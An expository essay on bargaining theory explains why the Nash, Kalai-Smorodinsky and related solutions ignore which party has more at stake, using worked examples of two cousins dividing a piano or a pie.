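# Why standard bargaining solutions ignore which party has more at stake

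## What is a bargaining solution, and what can "more at stake" mean?

Bargaining theory is a branch of game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people decide. It deals with parties who would all gain from some agreement but disagree about which one to make, such as an employer and a union negotiating wages, two states negotiating trade, or heirs dividing an estate. Nash (1950) gave the theory its modern form in *The Bargaining Problem*. He described a negotiation between two people by a set of pairs of numbers, and looked for a rule that would pick one pair from every such set. Economists call a rule like this a bargaining solution.

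Anyone who has settled a quarrel between two friends has probably wondered which of them cared more. Whether a bargaining solution can take this into account depends on what its utility numbers mean, and those numbers come from a theory about the choices of one person at a time.

### One person and three outcomes

Suppose Ana can have a piano, a guitar or nothing, and prefers them in that order. She might like the guitar almost as much as the piano, or only slightly more than getting nothing, and we can't tell which from the order alone.

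We can use lotteries to assign numbers to outcomes based on Ana's preferences. Suppose she can choose between the guitar for certain and a ticket that gives her the piano with probability p and otherwise nothing. She takes the ticket if p is close to 1 and the guitar if p is close to 0, and at some value in between, say 0.6, she is indifferent. If we assign 0 to getting nothing and 1 to the piano, the ticket has an expected value of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. The guitar must also get 0.6, because Ana finds it exactly as good as the ticket. The same method works for outcomes better than the piano. If Ana is indifferent between the piano for certain and a 50% chance of a concert grand, with nothing otherwise, then half the grand's number equals 1, so the grand gets 2.

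Numbers found in this way make up Ana's utility function. The method comes from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who published it in 1944, and the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* lists five conditions that preferences have to meet for it to work:

- Ana can compare any two options, even if only to find them equally good.
- Her preferences do not run in circles.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, then some lottery between A and C is better than B, and some other lottery between them is worse than B.
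- Mixing two options with the same third option, at the same odds, does not reverse her preference between them.
- She cares about the final odds of each prize and not about how many draws it takes to get there.

Someone who won't accept any risk of death, however tiny, to get a slightly better prize breaks the condition about A, B and C, and has no such utility function. But von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that whenever preferences meet all five conditions, such a utility function represents them, and that any two such functions for the same preferences differ only in their zero and unit.

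The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary. If "nothing" is set at 10 and the piano at 60, the guitar is worth 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 40. In Nash's notation, if u represents a person's preferences, then so does au + b, for any positive a and any b. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* compares this with temperature. Twenty degrees Celsius is twice ten, but the same temperatures in Fahrenheit are 68 and 50, and 68 is not twice 50. Ratios between differences do stay the same. For Ana, the step from nothing to the guitar is one and a half times the step from the guitar to the piano on both scales (0.6 against 0.4, or 30 against 20).

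Rescaling Ana's utilities, which means multiplying them all by the same positive number, therefore changes none of her preferences or choices. No choice she makes between lotteries could show that the piano's utility is 1 rather than 1,000. The numbers also reflect her attitude to risk, not just how much she likes each instrument. A person who hates risk will demand better odds before giving up a sure guitar, so the guitar will get a higher number.

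### Ana, Ben and one piano

An aunt has left a single piano to Ana and her cousin Ben, and it cannot be divided. They can agree that one of them takes it, or agree to a lottery with any odds they like. No money changes hands. If they fail to agree, the executor sells the piano for charity. Each cares only about having the piano, so Ana is indifferent between Ben getting it and the charity sale, and the same goes for Ben if Ana gets it.

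We can set each cousin's utility at 1 for getting the piano and 0 for not getting it, and write each outcome as a point with Ana's utility first. Giving the piano to Ana is then (1, 0), giving it to Ben is (0, 1), and failing to agree is (0, 0). A lottery that gives Ana the piano with probability p and Ben the piano otherwise is (p, 1 − p), which lies on the straight line between (1, 0) and (0, 1). Lotteries that leave some chance of a sale fill in the triangle below that line.

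The triangle is the *feasible set*, which contains every pair of utilities the two parties could get from an agreement or a lottery over agreements. The *disagreement point* is the pair they get if they reach no agreement, here (0, 0). Nash assumed that the feasible set is convex, meaning that it contains the straight line between any two of its points, which lotteries guarantee. He also assumed that it is compact, meaning that it is bounded and includes its boundary, so any continuous function on the set reaches its maximum at some point in it. Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, write the problem as a pair (S, d), where S is the feasible set and d is the disagreement point. They add that S must contain at least one point that is better than d for both parties, since otherwise there is nothing to bargain about.

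A bargaining solution is a function f that assigns one point of S to every problem (S, d). Telling Ana and Ben to toss a coin for the piano settles only their case, whereas a solution must also give an answer for the employer and the union, and for any other pair whose situation has this form. The answer may well be a lottery, since Nash expressly allowed for a fair bargain in which chance decides who gains in the end.

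He was less clear about whether his solution is a forecast or a recommendation. It is supposed to determine what two rational people should expect to get, which sounds like a forecast, but also to represent the agreements they might accept as fair, which sounds like a recommendation. A forecast can correctly predict an unfair deal, so only a recommendation helps answer whether one party ought to give way to the other.

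Most solutions satisfy *Pareto optimality*, which requires that no feasible alternative be better for one party and at least as good for the other. Suppose Ana and Ben settle on a lottery that gives each of them a 40 per cent chance of the piano and leaves a 20 per cent chance of a sale. This agreement, the point (0.4, 0.4), is wasteful and fails the test because a fair coin would give them (0.5, 0.5). Every lottery without a chance of a sale passes, and so does giving the piano outright to either Ana or Ben. Pareto optimality rules out waste but doesn't determine which of the remaining points to choose, and the Nash solution and its rivals differ in that choice.

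Nothing so far depends on how badly either cousin wants the piano. Suppose Ben teaches piano for a living and Ana thinks the piano would look nice in the hall. Their utilities are still 1 for getting it and 0 for not getting it. Each cousin cares only about whether they get the piano, so anyone who wants it ranks these lotteries the same way, by the chance of getting it. We could write 10 for Ben instead of 1. The triangle's corners would then be (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 10), and it would look lopsided in Ben's favour, but the cousins' preferences and the agreements open to them would be the same.

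### Whose gain is larger, and who is better off

To hold that the piano would do more for Ben than for Ana, one has to add a judgement that the two utility functions do not contain. A judgement that one party's gain is larger or smaller than another's is a *unit comparison*. Write uA and uB for the cousins' utility functions. "Ben gains more from having the piano than Ana would" then becomes

uB(Ben has it) − uB(no piano) > uA(Ana has it) − uA(no piano).

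Multiplying Ana's utilities by a large enough number reverses the inequality, although nothing about Ana has changed. The inequality is meaningful only if her unit of utility is tied to Ben's, so that multiplying one function by ten requires multiplying the other by ten as well. Their zero points don't need to be tied together.

A *level comparison* is a judgement about who is better off, for instance that Ben without the piano would still be happier than Ana with it. A shared unit is not enough to make this judgement. If two hikers have altimeters that read in metres, but each set theirs to zero at their own camp, they can work out from the readings who has climbed further, but not who is standing higher. Someone watching from across the valley, by contrast, might see who is higher without knowing how far either has climbed.

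The two judgements can easily conflict. If Ana has just lost her job and Ben is thriving, Ana may be much worse off than Ben, but the piano would make more difference to Ben because he would use it every day. Giving it to Ana because she is worse off relies on a level comparison, while giving it to Ben because he would get more out of it relies on a unit comparison.

It is easy to read either kind of comparison into numbers that don't support it. Nash illustrated his theory with two men, Bill and Jack, who barter small goods, and he tabulated the utility of each good to each man. A pen has utility 10 to Bill and 1 to Jack, but this doesn't show that Bill wants it ten times as much. Nash warned that the utility functions in the table are arbitrary, and multiplying Jack's column by a hundred would make Jack seem to want the pen ten times as much as Bill. The table does establish that the pen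 adds two and a half times as much for Bill as a toy, which has utility 4 to him. Nash also assumed that each bargainer has full knowledge of the other's preferences. Bill can therefore know everything about what Jack would choose, in any lottery, and still not know which of them would gain more from the pen.

The same holds when the bargainers are moral theories. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, consider a person who is unsure which moral theory is true, and treat the theories as if they were parties negotiating over what the person should do. They assume that no theory's utilities have a privileged zero and that there is no privileged way to compare utility levels or units between theories.

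Comparisons between people may still be possible and meaningful, and parents make them between their children. But the comparisons have to be based on something other than von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities. What could provide a common scale is a separate question.

### Four things that "more at stake" can mean

Someone who says Ben has more at stake than Ana could mean any of four things, and people often switch between them within a single conversation.

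**A larger gain on a common scale.** Without the piano, Ben will lose half his pupils and Ana will have a gap in her hall. On this reading, Ben has more at stake because getting the piano is a bigger gain for him than for her. This requires comparing the two gains on a common scale (a unit comparison), but not judging which cousin is better off overall. It is probably what most people mean when they feel that one side ought to give way.

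**Having more at stake can mean that a decision matters more to a party than its usual decisions do.** Suppose each cousin is also hoping for a promotion. Ana would be indifferent between getting the piano for certain and a 10 per cent chance of her promotion, with neither otherwise. For Ben the figure is 60 per cent. Then the piano is worth a tenth of a promotion to Ana and six tenths of one to Ben. These ratios come from each cousin's own choices, and rescaling either cousin's utilities does not change them. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt draw the same distinction for moral theories. A choice can be high-stakes for a theory because it is more important than a typical choice according to that theory, and this requires no comparison of units between theories. It does require deciding what counts as typical, and using a different yardstick, such as a holiday instead of the promotion, could reverse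 which cousin has more at stake.

A high ratio is also compatible with a small gain. If Ben's usual decisions are as minor as where to have lunch, the piano may be fifty times as important to him as those decisions. Ana might be a surgeon, for whom the piano matters little compared with her usual decisions. She could still gain more from it than he would, measured on a common scale.

**A worse result if talks fail.** Ben has already sold his old piano to make room, so if the cousins fail to agree he will have no piano, while Ana will still have her decent upright. Saying that failure is worse for Ben could mean three things. It could mean that he would prefer almost any agreement to none, which we can tell from his preferences alone. It could also mean that he would be worse off than Ana after a failure, which is a level comparison, or that he would lose more than she would by it, which is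 a unit comparison. A bad fallback often leads to a worse deal, even though sympathy would favour a better one, because, as Greaves and Cotton-Barratt note, the party that stands to gain little from an agreement has the stronger bargaining position.

**A larger sum of money.** In an experiment by Roth and Malouf, two players had to agree on how to divide a set of lottery tickets. A player with 40 per cent of the tickets had a 40 per cent chance of winning a personal prize, and otherwise got nothing. In some games one player's prize was $1.25 and the other's was $3.75. Since each player could only win the prize or get nothing, we can assign these outcomes utilities of 1 and 0 for both players, which makes a player's expected utility equal to their share of the tickets. An even split then gives each player an expected utility of 0.5, but the expected winnings are about 63 cents for one and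 $1.88 for the other.

The theory has no common scale for comparing the players' gains, and money provides one only if a dollar does as much for one player as for the other. Few people would assume this if one player were a millionaire who would get $3.75 and the other a student who had skipped lunch and would get $1.25. Without that assumption, we can't conclude from the sums alone that the player with the larger prize has the larger gain. Nash let sums of money stand in for a person's utilities where these rise roughly in a straight line with the amount, but that is an assumption about one person's attitude to different amounts.

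## What does each solution do when one party's utilities are rescaled?

Some bargaining solutions pick the same lottery for Ana and Ben whether we write Ben's utility from having the piano as 1 or as 10, and others pick a different lottery when that number changes.

To write the solutions down, let gA be Ana's gain from an agreement, meaning her utility under it minus her utility at the disagreement point, and let gB be Ben's gain. Let mA be the most that Ana could gain from any agreement that leaves Ben no worse off than having no deal, and let mB be the same for Ben. Each solution chooses among the agreements that leave neither party worse off than no deal:

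- The *Nash solution* maximises the product gA × gB.
- The *Kalai-Smorodinsky solution* makes gA/mA equal to gB/mB and takes the best agreement for which this holds.
- The *relative utilitarian solution* maximises gA/mA + gB/mB.
- The *utilitarian solution* maximises gA + gB.
- The *equal-gain solution* makes gA equal to gB and takes the best agreement for which this holds.

Scale invariance requires that rescaling a party's utilities not change which agreement the solution picks. In *A Perspective-Invariant Approach to Nash Bargaining*, Nalebuff writes this as F(λS) = λF(S), where λ multiplies each party's utilities by a separate positive number. If Ben's utilities become ten times larger, his utility at the chosen point must too, so that the point still corresponds to the same lottery or division.

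We can check each formula by multiplying Ben's utilities by a positive number k. This multiplies every agreement's Nash product, gA × gB, by k, so the same agreement still has the largest product. In the Kalai-Smorodinsky and relative utilitarian formulas, Ben's fraction becomes (kgB)/(kmB), and k cancels. The utilitarian sum becomes gA + kgB, which multiplies the weight on Ben's gains by k. The equal-gain condition becomes gA = kgB, so Ben's gain, measured in his old units, must be 1/k of Ana's.

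Nakamura (2025), in *Weak independence of irrelevant alternatives and generalized Nash bargaining solutions*, notes that the Nash solution also maximises the product of the two fractions, gA/mA and gB/mB. It does so because mA and mB are constant within any one problem. All three scale-invariant solutions can therefore be defined using the fraction of the best possible gain that each party gets. The Nash solution maximises the product of the fractions, the relative utilitarian solution maximises their sum, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution maximises the smaller fraction.

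The utilitarian and equal-gain solutions use the gains themselves, which assumes that both parties' utilities are on a common scale. Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, compares adding utilities without a common scale to adding apples to oranges. Relative utilitarianism also adds utilities, but it sets the exchange rate between them by stipulation. Pivato (2007) writes in *Twofold Optimality of the Relative Utilitarian Bargaining Solution* that the solution in effect treats one party's best agreement as morally equivalent to the other's, and having no deal as equivalent for both.

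### The piano, with Ben's utilities multiplied by 100

If a lottery gives the piano to Ana with probability p and to Ben otherwise, their utilities are (p, 1 − p). On this scale, the Nash, Kalai-Smorodinsky and equal-gain solutions all pick p = 1/2, a fair coin. The utilitarian and relative utilitarian solutions rank every lottery as equally good, including giving the piano to either person for certain, because p + (1 − p) is always 1.

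Multiplying Ben's utilities by 100 changes the lottery's expected utilities to (p, 100(1 − p)). The Nash product, 100p(1 − p), still peaks at p = 1/2. The Kalai-Smorodinsky and relative utilitarian solutions both divide Ben's utility by his new maximum of 100, so the first still selects the fair coin and the second still ranks all values of p equally.

The utilitarian sum is now p + 100(1 − p), or 100 − 99p. This is largest when p = 0, so Ben gets the piano outright. Multiplying his utilities by only 1.01 would have had the same result.

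The equal-gain solution requires p = 100(1 − p), so p = 100/101. Ana gets the piano with a probability of about 99 per cent and Ben with a probability of slightly under 1 per cent, which gives each cousin an expected utility of about 0.99.

### A pie that can be cut

The piano is an extreme case because the cousins trade utility at the same rate everywhere along the line of lotteries. Suppose instead that they are dividing a pie and Ana gets the share x. Her utility is x and Ben's is √(1 − x), so a quarter of the pie gives him half the utility of a whole one. If they don't agree, neither gets any pie and both have a utility of 0.

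The Nash solution maximises x√(1 − x). Setting the derivative to zero gives 2(1 − x) = x, so Ana gets 2/3 of the pie.

The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gives both cousins the same fraction of the most they could gain. That maximum is 1 for each cousin, so the fractions are the same as the utilities and x = √(1 − x). Squaring gives x² + x − 1 = 0, so Ana's share is about 0.618. The equal-gain solution leads to the same equation here only because the two maxima are equal.

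The utilitarian sum, x + √(1 − x), is largest when giving Ana slightly more pie would add as much to her utility as it would take from Ben's. This means 1 = 1/(2√(1 − x)), so Ana gets 3/4. The relative utilitarian solution gives the same split, again because both parties' maximum utility is 1.

Doubling Ben's utilities makes them 2√(1 − x). The utilitarian sum, x + 2√(1 − x), now falls as Ana's share x rises from zero, so the utilitarian solution gives her nothing. The equal-gain solution requires x = 2√(1 − x), which raises her share to 0.828. The other three solutions leave the division unchanged.

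| Solution | Ana's chance of the piano | The same, with Ben's utilities × 100 | Ana's share of the pie | The same, with Ben's utilities × 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nash | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.667 | 0.667 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0.618 | 0.618 |
| Relative utilitarian | any | any | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Utilitarian | any | 0 | 0.75 | 0 |
| Equal-gain | 1/2 | 0.990 | 0.618 | 0.828 |

The two solutions that respond to scale move in opposite directions, even for smaller changes. When Ben's utilities are multiplied by 1.5, Ana's utilitarian share drops from 0.75 to 0.44, while her equal-gain share rises from 0.62 to 0.75. The utilitarian solution shifts pie towards the party who gets more utility from it, while the equal-gain solution shifts pie away from that party, who now needs less to match the other's gain.

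So a solution can be sensitive to scale and still favor the party with less at stake. Someone who objects that the Nash solution ignores how much the piano means to Ben would be even less happy with the equal-gain solution, which almost guarantees that he won't get it.

Nalebuff encountered both arguments in a real negotiation. The other company was 2,000 times the size of his and could buy ingredients much more cheaply, which would save $5 million. It asked for $4 million of this, arguing that money mattered much less to it, so an uneven split was needed to give both sides roughly the same gain. Nalebuff's side answered that a company that cared so little about money could easily give up $4 million, and that both sides would then make comparable sacrifices relative to getting everything. Both sides accepted that Nalebuff's company had more at stake, but they disagreed about whether it should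 get $1 million or $4 million.

The smaller company's argument corresponds to another scale-sensitive rule, which Rachmilevitch calls the equal-loss solution. Under this rule, both parties fall short of their best possible result by the same amount. In the pie example, it initially gives Ana a share of 0.618, as the equal-gain solution does, but her share falls to about 0.46 when Ben's utilities double. Nalebuff finds it hard to justify theoretically why equal gains should take priority over equal sacrifices, or the reverse. The dispute never produced a formula because the larger company bought the smaller one.

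### Nash's theorem

Nash arrived at the product by way of general conditions that a solution should meet. He proved that no other solution meets them all. In the list that Nalebuff gives there are four:

- *Pareto optimality.* Nash's own version is weaker than the usual one and excludes an agreement only if another one is better for both.
- *Symmetry.* If the feasible set stays the same when the parties swap places, they get equal utilities.
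- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives.* If the agreement chosen from a large set is still available in a smaller set contained in it, it is also chosen there.
- *Scale invariance.*

Nash numbered only the first three axioms as assumptions about the solution. Scale invariance followed from his account of utility, which doesn't fix the scale of a bargaining problem's graph.

The proof runs as follows, with the pie as an illustration.

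1. Put the disagreement point at (0, 0) and find the agreement with the largest product of utilities. There is one because the feasible set is compact, and only one because the set is convex. For the pie, it gives Ana 2/3 and Ben √(1/3), or about 0.577.
2. Rescale both parties' utilities so that this agreement becomes the point (1, 1). For the pie, we multiply Ana's utilities by 1.5 and Ben's by about 1.73.
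3. Now no feasible point has coordinates that add up to more than 2. Suppose one did. By convexity, the straight line from (1, 1) to that point would lie in the feasible set, and points on it close to (1, 1) would have a product greater than 1. But 1 is the largest product there is. The feasible set therefore lies on or below the line uA + uB = 2 and touches it at (1, 1). For the pie, an even split is now at about (0.75, 1.22), which adds up to 1.97.
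4. Draw a square that has one side on this line, is symmetric about the diagonal uA = uB and is large enough to contain the whole feasible set. If the parties could choose any point in the square, symmetry would put the solution on the diagonal, and Pareto optimality would put it at (1, 1).
5. The point (1, 1) also belongs to the feasible set, which is part of the square. By independence of irrelevant alternatives, it is the solution there too. Undoing the rescaling gives back the agreement with the largest product.

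The fourth step can use symmetry only because the second step has rescaled the utilities. Ana and Ben are in quite different positions with respect to the pie, so symmetry does not apply to their problem on the original scale. If their utilities were on a common scale, as they are when both measure willingness to pay, multiplying hers by 1.5 and his by 1.73 would replace their problem with a different one, and the proof would fail at the second step.

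The theorem also fails without scale invariance, because other solutions then meet the remaining three conditions. As long as the parties can always throw utility away, the equal-gain solution meets them (with Pareto optimality in Nash's weaker form). So does the utilitarian solution, if it breaks ties in favour of the more equal agreement.

### Other axioms, other solutions

Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, kept scale invariance but replaced independence of irrelevant alternatives with a monotonicity condition. Suppose new agreements become available that don't change Ana's best possible result, and that at every level of utility she might have, the most Ben could get is at least as high as before. Then Ben should not end up with less.

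The Nash solution can violate this. Suppose the cousins can share the piano, and keeping it in alternate months gives each a utility of 0.75. Giving it to one of them is worth 1 to that cousin and 0 to the other. The Nash solution picks alternate months. Now add the option of keeping the piano in Ana's hall and giving Ben a key, which is worth 1 to Ana and 0.7 to Ben. The product of their utilities is 0.7 with the key and 0.5625 with alternate months, so the Nash solution switches to the key. Ben's utility falls from 0.75 to 0.7, even though the new option only improves what he could get at any given utility for Ana. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution would pick a lottery between the key and giving Ben the piano, which is worth about 0.77 to each of them.

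Nakamura also criticizes independence, because it requires the choice to stay the same even when removing options has shifted the balance of bargaining power. According to Rachmilevitch, in *Bridging the Gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky Bargaining Solutions*, the Nash solution is the only independent solution among those that satisfy scale invariance, symmetry and a weak form of Pareto optimality, and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution is the only monotonic one. No solution that meets these conditions can therefore be both independent and monotonic. Both theorems assume scale invariance, so neither solution favors a party for having more at stake.

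Kalai (1977), in *Proportional Solutions to Bargaining Situations*, gave up scale invariance. A proportional solution uses the same ratio between the two parties' gains in every problem and picks the best agreement with that ratio. The equal-gain solution uses a ratio of 1. Proportional solutions satisfy monotonicity without restrictions because adding agreements can only move the chosen point further out along the same line, which never harms either party.

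Proportional solutions give up scale invariance, and they can also leave gains unused. If Ana can gain at most 1 from any agreement, and Ben could gain 5 without reducing her gain, the equal-gain solution still holds him to 1. That outcome satisfies Nash's weaker version of Pareto optimality but fails the usual one. The ratio between the parties' gains also has no meaning until someone has decided how Ben's units compare with Ana's. If we multiply Ben's utilities by 10, we can restore the old agreement by multiplying his side of the ratio by 10.

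The best-known axioms for the utilitarian solution concern timing. Suppose a coin toss tomorrow will decide which of two problems the parties face. They could agree today on a plan that covers both cases, or wait for the toss and then bargain. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, considered a linearity condition, under which planning and waiting give everyone the same expected utility. Linearity and Pareto optimality together imply a utilitarian solution. Myerson's concavity condition is weaker and requires only that planning ahead leave nobody worse off than waiting. Combined with Pareto optimality and independence of irrelevant alternatives, it implies that the solution is either utilitarian or egalitarian. These two families shift the outcome in opposite directions when Ben's utilities are scaled up, and the conditions don't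 favour either family.

### Is it irrational to insist on the coin toss?

The Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions both toss a coin for the piano. Peitler (2024), in *Rational Bargaining*, argues that this is a defect, though it may look like their most attractive feature. Suppose an arbitrator whose preferences satisfy the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions has to decide between the cousins. The arbitrator's utility for a fair toss is half the utility of Ana getting the piano plus half the utility of Ben getting it. Because this is an average, the toss may be as good as giving the piano directly to Ana or Ben, but it can't be better than both. No such arbitrator would have the toss as the only favourite, yet the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky solutions pick only the toss, so they are not rational in Peitler's sense.

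Peitler then looks for a solution that avoids this. It may name several agreements as equally good, and it has to satisfy two axioms about lotteries:

- *No benefit of randomisation.* If an agreement is among the best when lotteries are impossible, it is still among the best when they become possible.
- *Convexity.* If the feasible set is convex and two agreements are both among the best, then so is any lottery between them.

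The remaining axioms are Pareto optimality, scale invariance and weakened forms of symmetry and independence. Weak symmetry requires the set of chosen agreements to be symmetric if the feasible set is, so the chosen set may contain both "Ana gets it" and "Ben gets it" but not just one. Weak independence allows us to delete unchosen options only if each party's best possible utility stays the same. Peitler imposes this restriction because a party's best possible utility is the yardstick for all its other utilities, and deleting it would change the yardstick.

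The relative utilitarian solution is the only one that satisfies all six axioms, and the piano example illustrates the proof. Without lotteries, the options are (1, 0), (0, 1) and no deal. Pareto optimality excludes no deal, and weak symmetry then requires the solution to include both (1, 0) and (0, 1). When lotteries are allowed, the first lottery axiom keeps both points in the solution, and convexity adds every lottery between them. The solution is therefore the entire line segment on which the utilities add up to 1.

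Peitler also runs the same argument on a problem that adds the points (1, y) and (y, 1), for some y between 0 and 1, and gets the line on which utilities add up to 1 + y. To apply this to the pie, where utilities add up to at most 1.25, we set y to 0.25. The pie's feasible set fits inside this larger problem, has the same best possible utility of 1 for each cousin, and touches the line only where Ana has 0.75 and Ben has 0.5. By weak independence, that point is the solution. Scale invariance extends the result to problems in which the best possible utilities are not 1.

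Pivato also arrives at relative utilitarianism, but starts from an arbitrator who ranks whole bargaining solutions. The arbitrator will rank relative utilitarianism highest if the arbitrator can compare every pair of solutions, doesn't mind which party always gets its own way, prefers any solution that is better for everybody, and treats mixtures of solutions as expected utility theory would.

The relative utilitarian solution still doesn't respond to Ben's larger stake. Unlike the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, it can take from one party so that the other gains more, but it measures gains and losses as fractions of each party's best possible gain. Peitler recommends dropping scale invariance when the units have a meaning. If one person would pay $100 for an item and another would pay $50, it seems reasonable to give it to the first, but a scale-invariant solution has to treat them as if both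 would pay $50. If scale invariance is dropped and independence is restored to full strength, the axioms characterise the utilitarian solution.

A defender of the Nash solution might object that Nash assumed lotteries are always available, so an axiom about cases without them doesn't apply. Peitler agrees that the axiom has no force if we consider only convex feasible sets. But this defence leaves the Nash solution without an acceptable choice when lotteries are unavailable. For the piano, it would have to select at least one of the two direct gifts, and the axiom requires that gift to remain among the best options once the cousins find a coin. The Nash solution then selects only the toss, so any extension of it to cases without lotteries violates the axiom.

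The better defence is to accept the description and deny that it is a fault. Bradley and Stefánsson (2023), in *Fairness and risk attitudes*, describe two patients who need the same kidney equally, would benefit equally and have waited equally long. Many people think a lottery would be better than simply giving the kidney to one of them, although it would be equally good for either patient to get it. The economist Peter Diamond used a similar example in 1967 against utilitarian arguments. Preferring the lottery conflicts with State Dominance, a principle implying that two options are equally good if their outcomes are equally good however things turn out. One patient gets the kidney and the other doesn't, whether or not there is a lottery and whoever wins it.

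*Fairness, Risk Preferences and Independence* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2010) shows that even a small concern for fairness can conflict with the von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions. Suppose I prefer $8 for me and $5 for you to $7 each. Now suppose we toss a coin, and heads gives me $1,000 and you nothing. For tails, I might well switch to $7 each, since you have already taken the worse side of the bet. But heads pays the same whichever option I choose for tails, and the conditions don't allow a preference to reverse when the same third option is mixed into both alternatives. These preferences aren't obviously foolish, and governments do hold draft lotteries. The dispute is over whether a condition that seems sensible for one person's choices should also govern choices made on behalf of two people.

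Peitler replies that most of the coin's appeal has other sources. People may care about how a decision is made, and might mind losing less if they had a fair chance, which is a reason to toss the coin in public. Suppose that a public toss adds 0.05 to each cousin's utility, whoever wins. Each then has an expected utility of 0.55, the sum is 1.1, and the relative utilitarian solution also selects the toss. A coin also offers an obvious way to break a tie and stops a biased arbitrator from favouring a friend. Peitler thinks that a rational arbitrator can accept all of these reasons, and that the only idea left is that even a secret toss by an unbiased arbitrator is better than a direct gift.

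The point about public tosses resembles a common response to Diamond, made by the philosopher John Broome and others, that the description of an outcome should include the fairness of the procedure. Bradley and Stefánsson see some truth in this response but note that it leaves open exactly how to redescribe the outcomes. They prefer a theory in which people can value chances for their own sake, so that a 50% chance of a kidney may be worth more to a patient than half the value of the kidney. A bargaining problem in Nash's form cannot represent this, because its utilities are constructed so that a 50% chance of the piano is worth exactly half as much as the piano.

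In Peitler's sharpest test, the only available lottery destroys the piano with probability c and otherwise gives each cousin an equal chance of getting it. The Nash product is zero for a direct gift, because one cousin gains nothing, but positive for the lottery whenever c is below 1. The Nash solution, extended to this case, therefore chooses the lottery over a direct gift even when the risk of destroying the piano is 99 per cent, and so does the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution. The relative utilitarian solution chooses a direct gift even when the risk is only 1 per cent. Many people who like the fair coin would probably accept a small risk and refuse a large one, which none of the three solutions does.

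## Why make a solution ignore the scale?

Nash, Kalai and Smorodinsky, and Peitler derived three different solutions, and all of them assumed scale invariance. The reasons people give for this assumption don't fit together very well. Some hold that the utility numbers contain no information about whether Ben wants the piano more than Ana does. Others accept that he may want it more, but think this shouldn't affect her chances. A third group thinks it should affect her chances, but that nobody can find out whether he does.

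### The unit as notation

Suppose two clerks each prepare a file on the cousins' dispute for an arbitrator. Both ask Ana and Ben the same questions about lotteries and get the same answers. One clerk writes Ben's utility for having the piano as 1 and the other writes 100, and neither has made a mistake. If the arbitrator uses the utilitarian solution, Ben is guaranteed the piano only with the second file, so the result depends on which clerk's file the arbitrator uses.

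Roth and Malouf explain the axiom as requiring a solution to depend on the parties' preferences, not on how someone chose to write them down. This is hard to dispute when the numbers record only preferences. But suppose the clerks have tied the two units together, for example by entering what each cousin would pay in dollars. Then a file that lists 100 for Ben and a file that lists 1 describe him differently, and at least one of them is wrong. So the argument is a reason for the arbitrator not to read a comparison into numbers that don't contain one, but it is not a reason to avoid comparisons that have some other basis.

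### Fairness between people who want different amounts

Rachmilevitch defends scale invariance in a setting where the unit of utility has meaning. Bargaining theorists usually imagine the same two people in every problem, but Rachmilevitch lets each problem have its own pair, with utilities that measure willingness to pay. Doubling the second party's utilities then means replacing Ben with a different person, Bella, who would pay twice as much as Ben for any given slice of the pie. Scale invariance requires that Ana get the same share whether she bargains with Ben or Bella. Rachmilevitch calls this a principle of justice because it stops people from taking advantage of a partner who happens to have a low willingness to pay.

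The principle is attractive when willingness to pay depends on wealth. Ben may offer less than Bella because he is poorer, and giving him less pie for that reason would disadvantage him again. The principle is less attractive when the difference comes from need. If Bella would pay twice as much because she hasn't eaten since yesterday, it seems odd to say that her just share is exactly what Ben would have got.

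Rachmilevitch also interprets scale invariance in terms of risk. Suppose Ben may lose his share in an accident after the bargain is made. This risk multiplies his expected utilities by the probability that he keeps his share, so a scale-invariant solution leaves Ana's share unchanged. That seems fair enough if she didn't cause the accident. But suppose Ben lives on a flood plain, and there is a 90 per cent chance that a flood will ruin the piano within a month if he wins it. The Nash solution still assigns the piano by a fair coin toss, so there is a 45 per cent chance that Ben wins it and the flood destroys it, even though it would have stayed dry in Ana's hall.

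Scale invariance also protects Ana's share only against proportional differences in what the other party would pay. Suppose her willingness to pay rises in proportion to her share, while Ben would pay $20 for the whole pie and $10 for a quarter, following the square-root pattern of the earlier example. The Nash solution gives Ben a third. If his replacement would also pay $20 for the whole pie but only $5 for a quarter, and in proportion for other shares, the Nash solution gives the replacement half, even though this person would pay less than Ben for any slice smaller than the whole. Ana therefore gets more when her partner wants small slices more, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that her share shouldn't depend on how intensely the other party wants the pie. Upholding that idea would require a stronger axiom than scale invariance, and the Nash solution would not satisfy it.

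### What an arbitrator can find out

Mariotti, in *Fair Bargains*, thinks that comparisons of utility between people are meaningful and that an arbitrator who had them ought to use them. If playing the trumpet adds twice as much to Mr A's utility as playing the drums adds to Mr B's, this should affect how long each may play and disturb the other. But arbitrators rarely get such information. Mariotti quotes Jon Elster and John Roemer, who compare the problem to asking whether it was raining when Caesar crossed the Rubicon, a question that has a true answer we may never discover.

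An arbitrator in this position might at least want to avoid a decision that would look unjust if the facts came out later. Mariotti uses a minimal standard of justice that goes back to Patrick Suppes and Amartya Sen. Under this standard, an agreement is unjust if another agreement would make both the larger gain and the smaller gain bigger, regardless of which party receives which.

Suppose the arbitrator gives Ana an 80 per cent chance of the piano, and it later turns out that the piano is worth twice as much to Ben. On a common scale, the expected gains were 0.8 for Ana and 0.4 for Ben. A fair coin would have given Ana 0.5 and Ben 1. Both the larger and the smaller of the two gains would have been higher with the coin, so the 80 per cent lottery was unjust by this standard. Only the fair coin meets the standard whatever the true scale is.

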